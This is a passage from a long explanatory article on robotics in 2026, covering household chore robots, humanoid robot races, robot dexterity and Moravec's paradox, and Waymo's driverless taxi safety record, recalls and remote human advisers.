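after any second attempts within the minute allowed. A parent would probably be pleased with a robot that put away 13 toys out of 14, so the strict scoring makes it look less useful than it might be. The same scoring is entirely fair for a job such as turning off the stove after cooking.

A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, but it can't undo breaking a glass or burning an onion. This is one reason cooking is harder to automate than laundry, even where the individual movements are similar.

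### Which chores robots could do in February

*Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), rates the best robot they could find for each of 14 tasks. It counts only robots that worked without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those follow fixed routines. The ratings run from early research, where robots have shown only fragments of the task, to large-scale commercial use.

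| Household task | Rating in February 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Works in the lab | No commercial service for the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Works in the lab | Robots often fail on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Serious limits, even in the lab | No robot could load the dishwasher, put things away and wipe the surfaces |
| Take out the rubbish | Serious limits, even in the lab | No robot had lifted a bag out of its bin and closed it |
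| Water plants | Serious limits, even in the lab | Spills, and no tests on new plants |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | No robot had made pasta or a salad, apart from specialised machines |

Industrial tasks followed a similar pattern. Robots were picking varied goods in real warehouses with over 99% reliability, and Amazon's Vulcan worked at close to human speed. But robots had serious limits in connecting the cables inside a computer, even in the lab, and assembling IKEA furniture was in early research. In the best furniture demonstration, the robot positioned one kind of plank and a person drove in all the screws.

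Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain did not consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few people mind if the laundry takes half an hour while they are out.

They thought transfer was the main obstacle. Most demonstrations used a robot that engineers had fine-tuned for one task in one place, so viewers could not tell whether it would work elsewhere. Such a robot can be good enough for a warehouse, where the owner can keep the surroundings the same. In a home, someone buys a different duvet or moves the sofa, and nobody wants to retrain a robot each time.

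The best evidence of steady work in February came from folding, an unusually uniform job. DYNA Robotics' machines had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and the clients accepted 99% of them. In an earlier test, one of the company's robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. It failed on about five napkins, and none of those failures affected the next napkin. Under all-or-nothing scoring like Figure's, those five failures would have made the whole run a failure.

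### What has improved since

Figure's test in 30 homes shows the clearest progress on transfer to unfamiliar ones. Rivière and Denain had already credited Physical Intelligence with folding laundry and tidying in new homes, but Figure added a full humanoid body, many more trials and a fair comparison. Helix 2.5 used half as much data for the task as a Helix 02 network that Figure had trained in the place where it was tested, and matched its success rate.

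Other robots have since done some of the tasks that were missing in February. π0.7 can replace the bag in a rubbish bin, peel vegetables and slice a whole courgette. With a coach, it can toast a bagel. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots tidy a bedroom together in under two minutes, opening doors and hanging up clothes. But Helix 02 relied on data from the places where it would work, so the video is weak evidence that they could do the same in an unfamiliar bedroom.

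Specialists have been surprised too. In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of household challenges for robots, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. Physical Intelligence's robots managed many of them within months. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers. But Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average, according to Rivière and Denain.

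Other results are much worse. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. This doesn't contradict Figure's 56%, because Figure picked three chores and trained its robot for each of them, while a score across a wide range of chores includes those the robot was never trained to do.

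Figure counts 373 different tasks in every 1,000 hours of Index, and has so far shown that three transfer to homes the robot has never seen, with a separate version of the network for each. A robot that can do whatever a housekeeper does is a long way off if every new chore needs its own data and fine-tuning, but it may be much closer if robots can learn most chores from a few spoken lessons, as π0.7 learned to use the air fryer.

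Varied training data seems to help robots transfer what they learn to unfamiliar situations. When Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, without data from other robots in many homes, it correctly followed 33% of instructions in tests with unfamiliar objects, compared with 94% when that data was included. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data hurt its performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. Both results suggest that a company can improve transfer by recording more kinds of housework in more homes, which is expensive but needs no scientific breakthrough.

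### People who still help the robots

Companies have begun to offer home and office robots that can't yet do all the work alone, and people handle the rest. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO will arrive with only basic abilities of its own. For unfamiliar or complicated chores, the owner can book a session in which a remote expert supervises the robot, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The owner then has to let a stranger see inside the house through the robot's cameras.

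Even when a person controls such a robot remotely, it is less capable than a person in the room. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO in 2025, a 1X employee was controlling it, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Since a person was making the decisions, the slowness must have come from the robot's body or the remote controls.

By February, Loki Robotics had run commercial cleaning robots on campuses and in company offices for six months, in shifts of up to eight hours, but here too people had to take over by teleoperation in many unusual situations. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robots take out the rubbish at about a tenth of a person's speed.

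How much human help a robot needs largely determines whether it saves any labour. Suppose a robot fails at a share $f$ of its chores, and a remote operator then spends as long on each of those as the robot would have. One operator can look after about

$$N = \frac{1}{f}$$

robots that work all the time. At Helix 2.5's failure rate of 44%, that is about two robots. Since each robot may also be several times slower than a person, the operator could probably get more done by visiting the homes and cleaning them. At a failure rate of 1%, one operator could look after a hundred robots, and the service would need very little human labour.

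Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that did laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability could sell widely at around $20,000. An American household that has a cleaner visit weekly, at the average price of $175 a visit, would recover the robot's price in a little over two years. Figure 03 costs businesses $89,000, with a minimum order of ten, and isn't yet on sale to households. NOWnews reports that Figure hopes to rent it to households for about $600 a month and eventually sell it for less than $20,000.

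Customers can use Figure's Index app to book one of the people who record chores for Figure to come and help clean their home.

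## Running a race and peeling an orange: what robot bodies allow

Figure's two networks controlled the same kind of robot, so comparing them showed how much improving the software could help, but not what the robot's body would allow. Running and peeling an orange help to separate the limits of the body from those of the software. Humanoid robots now run faster than any person, but a leading robotics company has concluded that its gripper physically cannot peel an orange.

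### Faster than Usain Bolt

At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) compares its times with the men's world records. That April, a robot called Lightning, from the Chinese phone company Honor, won a half marathon in the same city. The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026) gives its time and the human record, which Jacob Kiplimo set in March.

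| Race | Winning robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 2 min 21.6 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

Tiangong Ultra averaged 10.6 metres per second over 1,500 metres, faster than Usain Bolt's average over 100 metres and slightly faster than the robot's own average over 400. Human runners slow down over longer distances as their muscles tire, but a robot can hold its speed while its battery lasts and its motors stay cool. Cooling was the harder problem in the half marathon, according to Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). Honor cooled its robot with a liquid system adapted from its phones.

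These times are much faster than the previous year's. The fastest 100 metres at the 2025 Games took 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026), and the winner of the 2025 half marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Only six of the 21 robots in that half marathon finished, according to Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026).

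Lightning steered itself, as did about 40% of the robots in the half marathon, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). Another Lightning, controlled remotely, was faster, finishing in 48 minutes 19 seconds even though it hit a barricade near the end and people had to help it up. To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which raised this one's to 57 minutes 59 seconds. An operator normally chooses only the robot's direction and speed, while software keeps it balanced and moves its legs.

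The robots that steered themselves had the route in advance. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that this was a specialised kind of autonomy, like that of the first self-driving cars, which could follow a lane. He would have been more interested in a robot that could cross an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone.

It is less clear whether the robots that broke sprint records in August steered themselves. More than 40% of the events at the Games required autonomy, and 凤凰网 lists an autonomous 100-metre race on the programme, but Live Science doesn't say how Tiangong Ultra was steered when it set its records.

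The half marathon also allowed more help than a human runner could have. Teams could change batteries at official stations without penalty, and each team could replace its robot up to twice, according to HK01's *人形機械人半馬賽* (2026). A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded its battery changes, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), which doesn't give the winner's total.

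Several of the 100-metre finalists, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish. Staff sprayed some with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Scott Walter, who analyses robotics companies for an investment fund, told Live Science that the winning machines had no hands and could not stop without crashing. Their designers had removed joints from the arms, hips and ankles to save weight.

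Obstacles slow robots down a lot. A smaller robot, Tiangong Omni, won its 400-metre race in 45.66 seconds but took 4 minutes 11 seconds, five and a half times as long, to win one with ramps, swinging tyres and a crawl under a low net, according to HK01. A person would also slow down on such a course. Another new event combined running, carrying a heavy load, passing and grasping objects, and getting round obstacles. Tiangong Ultra won it without human control in 7 minutes 38 seconds, according to 张 (2026). *视频|百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录*, the article reporting this, used pictures and video from one of the developer's main shareholders.

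### How a robot learns to run

Engineers now usually use a simulator to teach robots to run. The simulator is a program that calculates how a virtual copy of the robot would move. They train the robot with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a neural network receives points for good results.

The network reads the joint angles, the body's tilt and the requested speed, and sends each joint a new target position many times a second. At first the virtual robot falls over almost immediately. The program awards points for moving at the requested speed and subtracts points for falling, jerking or wasting energy, then adjusts the network to make movements that led to high scores more likely. Virtual falls do no damage, and a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Nikita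 Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot this way to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty.

The difficulty is that no simulator is exactly right. A network trained in only one version of the physics may come to depend on its errors, for instance by using a grip on the floor that real rubber doesn't provide. Engineers therefore vary the physics. Each virtual robot gets slightly different friction, weight, motor strength and delays, and training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that give

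$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\xi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right].$$

Here $\xi$ is one version of the physics, drawn from a range $P$ that the engineers choose. The network $\pi_\theta$ receives $r_t$ points at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later points count slightly less. A network that scores well across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, as long as the robot's real physics falls within that range. The engineers can then copy the network onto the robot's computer. If the range is too wide, the network may learn a gait that is safe on both ice and rubber but slow on either.

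Fern and his colleague Jonathan Hurst helped build Cassie, a two-legged robot that learned to run in simulation and covered five kilometres outdoors in 2021. The next year it ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds. It started and finished standing still, which the much faster robot sprinters of 2026 could not do. Fern thinks robots like Lightning probably use the same technique, and credits the recent progress to ordinary engineering and investment. Tiangong Ultra's developers gave it stronger, faster joints and more powerful motors, and tuned its software for each event, according to 新京报's *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026).

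So the method for controlling a running robot existed by 2021, and much of the improvement since then has come from better bodies. But a body built for running can be useless for other work. Lightning has huge hip and knee motors and small, light arms mainly for balance, so it suits racing much better than laundry.

### A key, a sock and an orange

Benjie Holson published his household challenges in September 2025, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. He expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within two months and thought the hardest might take a year to eighteen months. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within about three months, by Scientific American's count. That total seems to include peeling the orange, which the company doesn't count as a success.

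Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes fine-tuning an existing robot foundation model for the tasks, using under nine hours of data for most of them. The robots opened a self-closing door and went through it, turned a key in a lock, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a sock inside out and washed a greasy pan. They fully completed 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the average task.

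For comparison, the company fine-tuned a model that could process images and text but had not learned from the company's large collection of robot data. It never completed a task and got 9% of the way through each one on average. A few hours of demonstrations were therefore enough only for a model that had already learned a lot about movement.

Two of the gold-medal tasks were impossible for the gripper. It could not turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, because it was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The other task was to peel an orange, which a person would normally do by pushing a thumbnail under the skin. The robot did peel an orange with a metal tool, but this broke Holson's rules. Even with the tool, the task was extremely difficult because the robot had to keep track of which parts it had peeled and avoid crushing the fruit.

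Neither obstacle looks permanent. Physical Intelligence intends to make the gripper narrower, and a person without fingernails might also use a knife. Other companies have begun trying the tasks, and Sunday Robotics has completed the bronze-medal task of rolling up matched socks. Holson has since published a harder set of challenges. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. But he warns that a robot that succeeds in a video may fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He says each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

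At the August Games, robots also competed at making beds, serving drinks and tidying rooms. One stopped hanging up laundry to collect a parcel from the door, then went back to the laundry, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*.

### Why fingers are harder than feet

A two-legged robot touches only the ground as it runs. Its engineers know the exact shape of its feet, and they know its weight, which produces the largest forces. Small errors usually matter little, because a foot that lands a centimetre too far forward still holds the robot up, and the next step can correct for it. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jonah Siekmann and colleagues trained Cassie on simulated stairs of varying sizes, and it then climbed real stairs without cameras.

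Fingers touch thousands of different things, often in several places at once, and the robot doesn't know in advance how heavy, slippery or soft each one is. Suppose a gripper holds an orange of mass $m$ between two fingers, each pressing with force $N$. If $\mu$ is the friction between finger and peel, the orange stays put only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

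where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 200-gram orange and $\mu = 0.5$, each finger has to press with about 2 newtons. If juice gets on the fingers and $\mu$ falls to 0.2, that rises to about 5 newtons. A robot that keeps pressing with 2 newtons will drop the orange, while one that always presses much harder may crush it. A simulator that gets the friction wrong will teach the wrong grip.

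Peeling an orange is much harder to simulate than holding one, because the simulator would also have to calculate how the skin bends, where it tears and how firmly it sticks to the flesh. These properties vary between oranges and even across a single orange. Peeling is also harder to score than running, where a virtual runner gets points for every metre. A virtual hand moving at random will almost never peel anything, so it gets little indication of which movements to repeat.

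Varying the simulated physics can work for hands, but it can take a lot of practice. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in simulation. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time. A cube is also easy to simulate because it is rigid and always the same size.

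A walking robot can get most of the information it needs from its motors and a tilt sensor. Sensing is harder for a robot hand because its fingers often block a camera's view of the spot where they touch an object. Holson says that touch sensors are more expensive and delicate than cameras, and far less developed. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, but they can judge how hard a knife is pressing by using wrist cameras to see how far it squashes the bread. Holson had expected both the sandwich and the key to require force sensing.

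### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Sanjay Sarma, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly told The Business Times that finer skills are harder to automate.

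Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years seeing, moving and grasping, but began reasoning about abstract problems only recently. We therefore have excellent machinery for physical tasks and use it without noticing, whereas long division feels like hard work. As a result, we underestimate how difficult the physical tasks are and can't explain to a programmer how we do them.

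Physical Intelligence accepts this account but also blames a lack of data. A language model can learn from the enormous amount people have written about mathematics and law, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because readers already know how and the writer couldn't put it into words. On this view, a physical skill stops being especially hard for a machine once enough examples of it exist.

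Running helps distinguish the two explanations. Animals have walked on land for more than 350 million years, while grasping primate hands are perhaps 60 million years old. If the skills that have been evolving longest were always the hardest to automate, running should have been harder than handling objects. Robots mastered running first, and the missing-data explanation easily accounts for this, because a simulator can supply unlimited practice at running but not at peeling. The comparison is rough, because people have run upright for only about two million years. Evolution still explains well why so many people expected a robot that outruns Bolt to be able to fold a shirt.

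### Putting a person in control

Teleoperation offers a way to tell whether a robot's body or its software is holding it back. Let $h$ be a human operator's success rate on a task, $a$ the software's success rate with the same robot, and $B$ the best rate that any controller could achieve with that body. Then

$$B \ge \max(h, a).$$

If a human operator can do a task through the robot and the software can't, the software is at fault. If both fail, the test is less informative, because a delay, a poor view or clumsy controls may be hindering the operator. Joanna Stern's slow session with 1X's NEO was ambiguous for this reason.

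The household challenges already contain such a test. Robots usually learn these tasks from demonstrations, and Holson explains that before training, a person teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times. The body must therefore have been capable of every task taught this way, and better control could probably have prevented many of the failures. No operator could have demonstrated the shirt task with a gripper too wide for the sleeve.

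In April 2026, Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 directly with human operators. The company had collected its data on folding T-shirts with a small two-armed robot, and then tested π0.7 on the same task with two UR5e arms, which are much larger industrial machines. It had no data on folding laundry with this pair of arms. The arms are heavy and hard to stop quickly, and their grippers are fairly imprecise. Their size and position also differ from those of the smaller robot's arms, so π0.7 had to move them differently.

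The model folded the shirts successfully 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Expert operators did about as well on their first try at the task with the UR5e arms. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience and had helped collect the original folding data.

π0.7 therefore transferred a skill to an unfamiliar body about as well as the people who had taught it. But the operators would probably have improved with a day's practice, so 80% is only a lower limit on what those arms can do. Nor were the operators using their own hands, with which almost any adult can fold a T-shirt every time.

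The Decoder doubts that some of π0.7's other achievements were as new as they looked. One of the recordings related to the air fryer task shows a robot arm opening the drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very similar to loading a sweet potato. Similar recordings matter less for the shirts, because a recording of a small robot folding a shirt doesn't contain the movements a much larger robot needs.

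### Software or touch

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that software limits robots more than hardware does, citing recent progress from training in simulation. The races are good evidence that such training works, but not that software is the bigger limit, because much of the latest gain in speed came from motors and cooling. The shirts are better evidence for the claim about software, because π0.7 got an old industrial machine to fold them without any folding data for that machine or any change to its arms.

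Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, disagrees about hands. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that training robots on videos of people at work would not give them skilled hands, because the videos don't record what the people felt. He pointed out that engineers spent decades working out how to record speech and images well before AI learned to recognise them, and that nobody has done the same for touch. He cited an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match.

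Physical Intelligence's sandwich and key are the most direct reply to Brooks's argument, which suggests that tasks like these need touch. Surgery is another, because it shows that a mechanical hand guided mainly by sight can do extremely delicate work. Since 2000, surgeons have used the da Vinci robot to operate through small cuts, controlling its instruments from a console. Until a 2024 model added force feedback, they felt almost nothing through the controls and judged the force by watching how the tissue stretched.

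Brooks can fairly reply to the surgical example that the surgeons had already spent a lifetime learning with their own fingers what stretched tissue feels like, an experience that a network trained only on video never had. The 52% success rate doesn't refute him either, because nobody has shown whether more video would eliminate the remaining failures or whether that would require touch. A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks twice, with and without touch sensors.

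He also told Scientific American that people confuse performance with competence. A person who runs a half marathon can probably also walk through a crowd or catch themselves when they trip, but a robot that runs one may not be able to. He dismissed the Beijing race as a publicity stunt, which seems too harsh given how few robots had finished the year before.

Better software can make up for some of a robot body's defects, by choosing a tool, as with the orange, or by turning an object towards the camera. But it can't use information that never reaches the robot. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about tasks that people can already do by teleoperating existing robots, such as folding shirts. Brooks's argument is strongest where the hand has to work out of sight. A plumber who reaches behind a basin to start a nut on its thread works entirely by feel, and pipes would block most of the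 view from a camera on the wrist.

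## Driving in city traffic

Driving needs much less touch than plumbing. A driver's hands and feet work a few controls that stay in the same place, and the driver can see most of what matters through the windows. Small errors also do less harm. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. People had already driven cars for a century, so engineers only had to replace the driver's senses and judgement.

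Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. In May 2026 it was providing over half a million trips a week (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). By September it served the public in 14 American cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

### From the desert to paying passengers

In 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about seven miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009, and it became Waymo in 2016.

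In 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in one of Google's self-driving cars. Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix in 2018, usually with an employee at the wheel. In October 2020, 15 years after the desert race, it opened a driverless taxi service there that anyone in the area could use.

Much of that time went on rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, and each happens once in 10 million miles. A car then meets one of them every 10,000 miles, which is less than a typical American drives in a year. But after $m$ million miles, the chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind is

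$$e^{-m/10}.$$

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) drew on 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators on board. In this example, a fleet that had driven that far would not have encountered about 540 of the 1,000 kinds of rare event. Engineers can simulate rare events, but only those they have seen or thought of.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, which is more than 300 lifetimes of driving. A fleet with that much experience would almost certainly have encountered all 1,000 kinds. People need far less practice because they can usually apply what they know to a new situation. For example, a driver who has never seen a flooded road still knows that deep water can carry a car away.

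### How often the cars crash

The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive, which is 68% fewer. Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

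Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

Companies must report far smaller bumps to the government than people report to the police, so the IIHS researchers had to decide which crashes to count. They examined 736 crashes from several companies and judged that 22% would probably have been reported to the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). Those judgments could be wrong, because the companies write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model for similar sorting, and the model missed 18 of 241 injury crashes because the descriptions didn't mention the injury. But even if IIHS had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, Waymo's corrected rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

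Waymo's own analysis covers more driving and more severe crashes. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on 56.7 million miles, and Waymo has since applied it to all 271.3 million. The table compares Waymo's crashes, including those that were somebody else's fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the top two rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

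| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

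Because the counts are small, the true reduction could be between 85% and 99% for serious crashes, and between 79% and 85% for all injury crashes.

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of the remaining crashes, and in most of them someone else drives into the driverless car. Jang examined such crashes across all companies, counting only those severe enough to injure someone, set off an airbag or require a tow. Other vehicles hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front. Waymo can prevent only some of these crashes by improving its driving.

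### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

People don't report every crash, so Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction to the figure for serious injuries.

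The benchmark covers everybody on the road, including drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic brakes. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people in recent cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The age of people's cars therefore explains little of the gap. A passenger would want a sober, attentive driver, but Waymo says there isn't enough data on how far such people drive to calculate a crash rate for them.

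Driverless taxis are also often empty, so there may be nobody inside to hurt. Jang found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes, and calculated that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less common. This is a good answer, because empty cars make Waymo's crashes look milder but can't explain why it has so few.

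Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in November, up from 42 in May. Tesla claims its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but Waymo counts injuries regardless of who caused them, so the two records aren't comparable.

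### How many miles it takes to prove a car is safe

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries because they are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how much driving a comparison would need in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same death rate $\lambda$, its chance of covering $n$ miles without a death would be $e^{-\lambda n}$. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than people, that chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

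$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to go that far.

Waymo had almost reached this distance by the end of June 2026. Its total was 220.6 million miles at the end of March, and its cars drove about 50 million more over the next three months. At that pace, they would have passed 275 million in early July and reached roughly 350 million by the end of November.

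But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national death rate also includes crashes like that. Allowing for one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi, because it includes fast rural roads and freeways. If the rate for comparable city driving were half as high, the required distance would double. The calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same throughout, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in deaths. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, since Waymo had three such crashes and human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance.

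### Floods, roadworks and police officers

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle. The child had minor injuries. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the company says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal officials opened an investigation.

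In many of the failures that led to recalls, an ordinary driver would have known what to do. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road, slowed down and drove in. The software had detected the water but still let the car continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and suspended its service in the city.

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which its taxis entered closed sections of freeway in Phoenix and San Francisco. After freeway rides resumed, three cars drove into an active construction zone in California on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from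 its freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

By the end of November, Waymo had recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice more, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

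None of this contradicts the crash figures, which leave out freeways and near misses, but it shows that we can learn little from them about new conditions. If Waymo's software misreads a row of cones, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake, whereas a person's mistake is limited to one driver. Once the company finds a fix, it can correct all the cars with one update.

### What the service still needs

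Waymo opens one area at a time. It planned to map the streets in Germany and test its cars there with specialist drivers at the wheel before launching (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). But expansion has become faster. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities within a week in October (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

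Weather also limits Waymo. KEDT reports that Waymo's northernmost service area is Denver, and Waymo says its safety comparison includes no appreciable snow. Its newest cars carry 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, while a human driver relies on two eyes and mirrors.

People also advise the cars from a distance. When a car's software can't interpret a scene, it can send an adviser pictures and a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The adviser answers or suggests a route, but the software still steers and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion. If the answer is slow, the car usually just waits. In teleoperation, the person would steer and brake over the network. At 30 miles per hour, a car would travel 3.4 metres during a quarter-second delay before it responded.

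During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars handled thousands of dark traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the human advisers fell behind. Some cars stopped in the road while waiting for a reply and blocked traffic.

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 advisers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That is roughly one for every 43 cars, so even if the advisers were always busy, the average car would get help only about 2% of the time. Human advice is therefore a small part of the driving, though the service may still depend on it.

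The figure leaves out the people who clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the driverless car was often standing still when the other one hit it. Companies tow any car that can't start driving itself again, even if the damage is as light as a cracked bumper, which often wouldn't stop a person from driving home.

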